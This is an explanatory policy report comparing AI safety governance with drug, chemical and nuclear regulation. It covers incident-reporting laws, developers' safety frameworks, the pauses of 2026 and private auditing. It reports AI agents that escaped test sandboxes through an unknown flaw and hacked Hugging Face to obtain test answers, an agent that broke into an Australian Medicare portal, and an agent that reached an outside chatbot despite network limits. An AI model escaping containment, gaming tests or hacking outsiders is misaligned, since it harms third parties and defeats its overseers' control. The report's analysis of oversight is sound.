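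| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A "serious incident" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a reporting rule for firms that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the firm must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York has the same 24-hour rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

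The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in the EU to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets the deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models.

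California gives AI developers the same 15 days that the FDA gives drug firms, but they have to report far less. One patient's unexpected liver failure is enough to trigger a drug report. SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
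- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three kinds require actual harm. A drug firm must report unexpected injuries partly so that the FDA can act before there are many of them. Officials would hear of an AI accident that killed more than 50 people even if the developer didn't report it.

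The reports are short. A developer states the date, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, and adds a brief description. The public cannot see these reports, whereas anyone can search the FDA's database of drug reactions. California will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and these are confidential too. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

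SB 53's defenders can say that the law was meant as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's purpose as gathering evidence while leaving developers free to choose their safety practices. The report also concludes that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents harmed outsiders while the company was internally testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous requests and put the models in an environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). One of the models was not yet available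 to the public.

Hugging Face found the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. In August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena explain that only the rule on deceptive models could apply, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, but it was unclear whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The report is supposed to prompt an investigation, but a developer would have to investigate first to learn whether it must report the incident.

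The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches would probably fit such an attack better, although the Act is harder to apply to an unreleased model.

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, but they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or response. The FDA, by contrast, can inspect a drug firm's factories and trial records without letting the firm set such terms. OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena in September, and his office says the company has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

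Bonta sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and he calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents. No court has ruled on the claims.

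The second case took longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It obtained non-public statistics and file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents that a minister tabled in parliament:

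| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, and at least 29 days after its security team knew of it. If California's 15-day limit had applied, it would have run out by 27 August. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, and had learned that it was better to share even partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Under drug law,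 the 15 days begin before the firm has worked out the cause.

OpenAI deserves some credit. It searched its own records and told the Australians about a breach that they might not otherwise have discovered, as Kwon agreed. It has since informed more than 100 organisations of such incidents. In early October it told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, and Kwon said the company would support mandatory disclosure. In August OpenAI had already asked California to strengthen SB 53.

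Australia set up a taskforce, which is considering whether the breach was a crime. In California, an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November that developers report more kinds of incidents and report critical ones within 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The legislature would have to pass these changes.

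### Permission to begin testing

A drug in a laboratory harms nobody until someone takes it, so a regulator can control nearly all the danger to the public by controlling sales and human trials. But an AI agent can harm outsiders while it is still being tested, if it has internet access or finds a way to get it. In these incidents, neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government was a customer or had agreed to take part in a test.

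Controls at the point of sale would not have prevented either breach. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, wants developers to convince a regulator that a model is safe before they release it, as drug firms must convince the FDA, according to the Financial Express. This could keep dangerous models from the public, but developers would have to run more tests. If the rule covered only release, it would encourage the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face attack without making that testing safer.

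American drug law had a similar gap before 1962, when a firm could hand out an unapproved drug widely by calling it investigational, as Merrell did with thalidomide. A firm must now send the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan, then wait 30 days before giving the drug to anyone. The FDA can forbid the trial or stop it later, which it calls a clinical hold, if the risk to volunteers is unreasonable or the firm has not supplied enough information to judge the risk. During the trial, the firm must report within seven days any unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused.

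Rules for trials also limit how many people face a new danger at once. In London in 2006, researchers gave the experimental antibody TGN1412 to six healthy men at intervals of about ten minutes. All six had received it before the severity of the first man's reaction was clear, and all suffered organ failure but survived. European regulators then advised researchers to leave more time between the first few volunteers. An AI developer could likewise run a few agents and study what they do before starting hundreds more. In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and about 700 joined in.

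An AI version of trial permission would apply as soon as a model could harm outsiders. It would cover training in which a model can use tools or reach other computers, tests of dangerous abilities with the safeguards off, and wide use by the developer's own staff. The developer would explain how it will contain the model, who will monitor it, and what would make the developer stop the work. It would report any escape within days, even if nobody was hurt. The regulator could halt the work until the developer had fixed the problem.

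The California panel's proposals would bring AI oversight somewhat closer to drug oversight. Developers would need independent testing throughout training, development and release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). State officials could also order a developer to halt a model immediately, and the developer could challenge the order in court. To issue such an order, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, whereas the FDA can stop a drug trial simply because it has too little information.

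A system of permission for trials would be harder to run for AI than for drugs. OpenAI's review of past activity covered billions of test and training runs, so a regulator could not approve each one. It would have to approve a general plan, as the FDA approves a trial plan rather than each dose. The regulator would also need staff who understand computer security as well as the developers do, and if it were slow, it could delay tests that make models safer.

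Even a good reviewer might have accepted OpenAI's plan, since the agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. A duty to report early signs of trouble might have helped more. If OpenAI had been required to report irregular activity within 15 days of noticing it, a regulator would have heard about the May activity by mid-June, before the agent broke into the Medicare portal and about a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

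## AI firms' own safety rules and how they have kept them

No American agency has to approve the training or testing of an AI model, so OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals decide for themselves when to stop. Most of the large developers have published a safety framework, a document describing which dangerous capabilities the firm tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a document, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

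### How a safety framework works

The frameworks have a common structure. The developer names a capability that could contribute to a disaster, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for that capability and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, or the developer can't show that the model is below it, the developer has to add safeguards before going further. These include filters that block dangerous requests, closer monitoring, and better protection of the model's weights against theft.

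The three leading developers set out their safety rules in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's current rules may not last much longer, since the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

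| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated research and misaligned AI |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
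| What happens if rivals are careless | Most duties to pause no longer apply | OpenAI may lower its own requirements | Google DeepMind warns that its security measures will do less good |

Anthropic has two thresholds for how much a model could help people make chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few hundred leading specialists who could design a new weapon as deadly as Covid-19.

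The threshold for automated research is the most precise. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Suppose that developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, they would make two years of gains in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

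In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold does not apply if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress dwindle, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic wants to catch the point at which progress begins to accelerate itself. So a developer could depend on AI for most of its progress and still be below the threshold.

METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year ago, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*. The estimate does not show whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold, because the company compares the pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In November, just before selling shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its safety framework, according to a *Financial Times* report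 summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Max Tegmark leads, accused the company of racing towards AI that can build itself.

OpenAI has a High and a Critical level for each danger. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the High threshold for hacking is vague and that it is unclear how much assurance the safeguards must give.

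Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added another set, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk welcomes the addition but finds the new governance section thin.

A drug firm chooses the main outcome of a trial in advance, and the FDA can object to it. AI developers have moved towards fixing less of their tests in advance. Anthropic's first policy specified how much computing power to use in drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, and required a sixfold margin between a warning sign and the danger itself. Anthropic dropped both rules in October 2024 because it found that such methods became outdated. Its current policy requires a strong argument that catastrophic harm is unlikely. This is more flexible, but Anthropic both writes the argument and judges whether it is strong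 enough.

### Who decides and who can change the rules

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk is acceptable. They explain their reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months, and separately when a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. If their case rests largely on the argument that other firms' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic, must also approve it.

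The reports can be frank. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden goals that conflict with their training. If they did have such goals, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm.

Anthropic must show each full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, and staff can report breaches of its safety policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside body checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Outside experts have to review a Risk Report only if the trust asks, or if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk.

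Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes added checks, such as one in April that gave the trust the power to approve the outside reviewers. Others gave the company more freedom, such as one that ended the sharing of full reports with all staff who had ordinary security clearance.

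An earlier change shows the danger of this arrangement. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its ASL-3 security standard had to protect models against. ASL-3 is the set of safeguards for models that might help a beginner make a weapon. Eight days later Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic justified the removal by saying that misuse by many users was more likely than theft by the few employees capable of it. That may be right, but a drug firm that wanted to drop a requirement a week before its product had to meet it would need the FDA's consent.

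Anthropic was also cautious that month. It applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established this.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, management decides, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Changes to the framework go through the same process. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind may not release a model widely until an internal body has approved a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable.

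California's SB 53 gives these promises some legal force. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. But the developer still writes the framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI has written a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the baseline requirements of California and EU law, and Anthropic also deals with legal requirements in separate documents. Promises that go beyond the legal minimum can therefore remain voluntary.

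### Models and training runs that firms held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's safety framework did not require this limited release, because none of its thresholds concerns hacking, and no law required it either. In June, Anthropic released a version with strict safeguards, but the US government soon forced the company to withdraw it.

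OpenAI faced a similar decision in August. On the 7th, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. By then its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On the 18th it disclosed that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and had put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for tighter safeguards throughout training.

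Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new safety monitoring added about 20% to the computing power OpenAI needed. If that applied to a whole training run, a ten-week run would take twelve weeks on the same chips.

OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserves the stronger abilities for vetted users such as security specialists. OpenAI set these limits because its framework requires stronger safeguards at the Critical level. But the release began only 27 days after OpenAI's first public warning, and OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough.

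Another halt followed an incident on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in a training exercise used a flaw in the network's settings to send a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports from OpenAI's own account that a monitor noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two further barriers.

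OpenAI has since built a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system would have shortened the September delay only if staff had spent that time trying to carry out an order rather than deciding whether to give one.

In late September OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company was weighing the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because AI systems are harder to analyse than aircraft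 or nuclear plants.

Most of OpenAI's restraint came after an escape or an attack. The company noticed irregular activity in May, but the pauses came only after the agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI showed more foresight when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because it found the problem in its own tests before the public had the model.

Anthropic gave the clearest example of a firm slowing down without an incident forcing it to. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company would start pre-training its next model, the first and largest stage of training, in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern had prompted the delay. The company could extend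 the delay if the safeguards were not ready.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American firms are often only a few months apart. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over a rival. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Despite the delay, the shares rose 8% after the announcement, according to the *Financial Times* as cited in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

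A single day's rise has many possible causes. Still, if investors value visible caution, firms face less pressure to skip safety work than the example of two racing firms suggests. The delay also came early in development, before the model had customers. Delaying a finished model by six weeks while rivals were already selling a better one would be a harder test.

### The promise to pause

Nine months before that delay, Anthropic had given up its promise to pause. Earlier versions of its policy had committed it not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The version of 24 February 2026 replaced this commitment with two lists, one of steps Anthropic plans to take by itself and one of steps it thinks the whole industry should take. Protection against well-resourced attackers such as hostile states was once required for future models but is now mainly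 a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, meaning one past the automated research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safety measures. Neither promise applies in a close race with a rival that lacks such measures, which is when a firm is most tempted to neglect safety. In that case, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement.

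Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. This resembles the earlier example in which the only firm that tests loses the race. The argument depends on Anthropic being safer than the firms that would overtake it. Any developer can believe this of itself, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

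The research centre GovAI stressed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and that it added Risk Reports and a published list of safety goals. Critics were more concerned about the broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on Anthropic's earlier promises when making important decisions.

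Withdrawing a promise openly is better than keeping it on paper and breaking it in a crisis, but the original promise was valuable because it applied even when pausing would be expensive. When it delayed in November, Anthropic voluntarily did what it had stopped promising to do. Withdrawing the promise therefore did not show what the company would do next, but it did mean that nobody could count on a delay.

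Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

These clauses make each firm's rules depend on the least careful developer. If one firm releases a model that gives dangerous help with hacking and has few safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own rules after taking the required steps. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors stops applying if the careless firm is among those with a highly capable model. A drug firm can't relax its own testing when a rival skips a trial, because the FDA will refuse the rival's drug.

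### Late reports and outside scores

Developers have also failed to keep simpler promises. In July 2023 the leading firms promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on major new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing this first release as experimental, and published a short report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its report in August.

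In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling very capable AI. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team doing this research, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share.

In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments by dividing the promises into specific actions and looking for public evidence of each. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of these may have had good security that they chose not to describe, so the scores reflect what companies disclosed as well as what they did.

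At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Ten of them are on METR's list of companies that have published one, along with two firms that joined the commitment later. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline and finished it in August 2025.

For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, eight experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. The other five, including Meta and xAI, scored between about 1 and 1.2. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a global catastrophe. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, but the experts awarded the grades.

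SaferAI, a French non-profit, compared AI developers' risk management with good practice in other dangerous industries and in July 2025 scored no developer above 35%. It ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, as the Index did, so their order does not seem to depend on one group's opinions.

The scores are less useful for predicting how a firm will behave. Anthropic led the Index less than three months before it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI scored well on the White House commitments, which included testing models before release, but in 2026 its agents escaped during such testing. Scorers can check that a firm runs tests and publishes results, but they usually can't see whether it runs the tests safely.

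Anthropic also grades itself against its published safety goals. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. The goal is specific enough for others to judge, but Anthropic itself made the comparison that showed it had succeeded.

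### The decisions beside those of drug firms

The main decisions of 2026 can be put to the same questions as those of the drug firms.

| Decision | Did US law require it? | Known cost to the firm | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February) | No, and no law forbade it | Criticism | Anthropic published the new policy |
| Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview off general sale (April) | No | About two months of public sales | Anthropic announced it |
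| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | No | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | OpenAI announced it |
| OpenAI limits Astra's hacking features (September) | Only so far as California makes firms follow their own frameworks | Some customers | OpenAI announced it, and users can test it |
| OpenAI stops training its top models (September) | No | 11 days | OpenAI announced it |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | No | Sales of a finished model | Press reports |
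| Anthropic postpones pre-training (November) | No | At least six weeks | Anthropic announced it |

In all six cases of restraint, the firm did more than the US government asked. This is only weak evidence that AI developers, like some drug firms, can be more careful than the state, because the government sets hardly any standard for them to exceed. The one time the government intervened directly, over the public version of Mythos, it was stricter than the firm.

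Drug firms were most willing to hold back products that were not yet earning money, while Merck and Purdue resisted doing so once their products were selling. The AI developers' decisions in the table fit this pattern. They delayed training, restricted new features or kept new models from sale, but none took an established product away from customers. The record of 2026 is therefore not a good test of whether a developer would voluntarily withdraw a model that brought in billions of dollars a year.

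Outsiders also had less information than the FDA has about a drug. A drug firm has to give the FDA its trial plans in advance and its results when it applies for approval. For most of these decisions, the public knew only what the developer chose to announce. Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic would have begun pre-training in November without the new safety work, because the company had not committed to a public schedule. For registered drug trials, a public registry records changes to the dates.

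Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities, and Google disclosed this in September after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. In November OpenAI agreed to let in four outside evaluators, though Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they would get less access than Sam Altman had promised.

Outsiders could not have ordered most of this restraint in time either. California's attorney general sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack, asking a court to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he objects to. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he calls the company's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened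 its safeguards.

If the court agrees with him, developers could face penalties for describing safeguards they do not have. That would make their published rules more binding, but it could also encourage them to promise less. Anthropic already describes its safety goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. Drug firms can't avoid trials by promising less, because the FDA decides what they must prove.

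AI developers have become less confident in self-governance. Anthropic's policy states that outside bodies would ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. When Amodei announced the November delay, he also proposed that regulators should be able to block the training, internal use or release of any model, including Anthropic's, whose risks they consider unacceptable.

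## Private auditors and industry bodies

Checks by a private body are a middle option between letting a firm judge its own safety work and requiring it to get a state licence. These checks have worked well in some industries and badly in others. The most important factors have been who picks the checker and what happens after a bad report.

### Private checks inside drug trials

Drug trials have two private checks. An institutional review board must approve the plan before anyone enrols. Some boards belong to hospitals or universities, and others are companies that charge for each review. Large trials usually also have a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who look at the results while the trial is running. In a blinded trial, the committee may be the only group that could see that the drug was killing people. The firm appoints and pays the committee,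 which can only give advice.

In December 2006 the committee monitoring a trial of Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib counted 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group, and advised Pfizer to stop. Although Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug, it ended the trial and dropped torcetrapib at once.

The FDA gives such advice much of its force. It can refuse to consider data from a trial that no review board approved, and can disqualify a board that does its job badly. If Pfizer had ignored its committee, it would have had to report the same deaths to the FDA a year or two later.

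These checks can still fail. In 2009 GAO investigators invented a company and a surgical gel and sent a deliberately risky trial plan to three commercial review boards. Two rejected the plan and the third approved it. A real firm could have gone from board to board until one approved its plan. After pressure from the FDA, the board that had approved the plan closed within months.

Merck's VIGOR trial of Vioxx also had a monitoring committee. According to NPR, the committee learned in November 1999 that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or suffered serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. It let the trial continue to its planned end. The committee chairman's family owned about $73,000 of Merck shares at the time. The committee may have had good scientific reasons to continue, since the trial was close to finishing, but outsiders could not be sure.

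### Chemical firms and nuclear operators

In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that committed companies to codes of good practice. The association required its members to join, but in the programme's early years no outsider checked whether they followed the codes, and the association did not punish those that did little to follow them.

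Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members with other chemical firms, using the toxic emissions that factories reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. Firms that polluted more than others in the same type of business were more likely to be members. Members also reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. In a 2013 study of plants over a slightly longer period, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

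The factories measured their own emissions, so a member that measured more thoroughly could have looked dirtier than it was. The association later required members to be certified by outside auditors, so the studies describe the programme at its weakest. But that early version is closest to what AI developers do when they publish a safety framework and check it themselves.

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that policed itself well. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers from other companies. It grades the plants and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

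The nuclear plant operators had an unusually strong reason to care about one another's mistakes. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because the public would blame the whole industry for another serious accident. The operators also had to share the cost of one through their insurance pool. Most of them sold electricity in separate regions, so they could share their best methods without losing customers.

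Even so, INPO sometimes needed the regulator. Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years while the owner did little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, found operators asleep in the control room and shut the plant. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's managers were at fault, and the top executives left in 1988. Reactors became more reliable in the decades after 1979, but the commission tightened its rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

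As with nuclear operators, an accident at one AI developer can lead to rules for all of them. Unlike nuclear operators, AI developers compete for the same customers, so one might gain business from a rival's disgrace. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. It has concentrated on shared research, good practice and information about threats, whereas INPO's most effective tools were inspections and grades.

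### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on private auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories must hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the bill. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different system on 473 factories over two years. For 233 of them, chosen at random, they made these changes:

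- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Other technicians measured some of the same chimneys and pipes again shortly after the auditor had visited.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke. The researchers' own technicians found that 59% did. Many auditors had simply written down a figure just below the limit.

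Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit. The factories cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator could close a factory for extreme violations.

The results show that the auditors already knew how to measure pollution before the changes. Duflo and her colleagues made the changes at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

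An invented example shows why an auditor might lie. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a client it could keep for five more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 60 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor an expected $3 million. If a false report has a 2% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $150 million to make honesty more profitable. At a 20% chance, it would have to exceed only $15 million. If an agency assigns the auditor, a critical report loses no business, and a much smaller penalty would be enough to deter a false report.

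Honest reports also need a regulator that acts on them. The same four researchers later arranged for the state to inspect some Gujarat factories twice as often, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The regulator mostly punished extreme polluters, and its inspectors were better at finding those when they chose which factories to visit than when the visits were random.

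### Regulators that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license private companies to act as regulators and require every AI developer to buy the services of one. The private regulators would write the detailed rules, test the products and compete for clients. The government would check whether each regulator's clients met the targets and withdraw its licence if they did not.

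Private regulators could pay enough to hire engineers from the labs, and could change a test in weeks without waiting for a legislature. But developers would choose their own regulator, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, so a regulator could win clients by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring results. That could work for harms as frequent as car accidents, but it would work badly for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a lax regulator and a strict one would both have a perfect record until it did. Officials would instead have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes the same expertise the scheme was meant to supply.

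Paolo Bova and colleagues (2023) modelled how a government might pay private regulators. If the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, developers learn how hard the regulators are looking and adjust, and the regulators have little reason to improve their tests. The researchers recommend paying regulators unless they miss something they should have caught.

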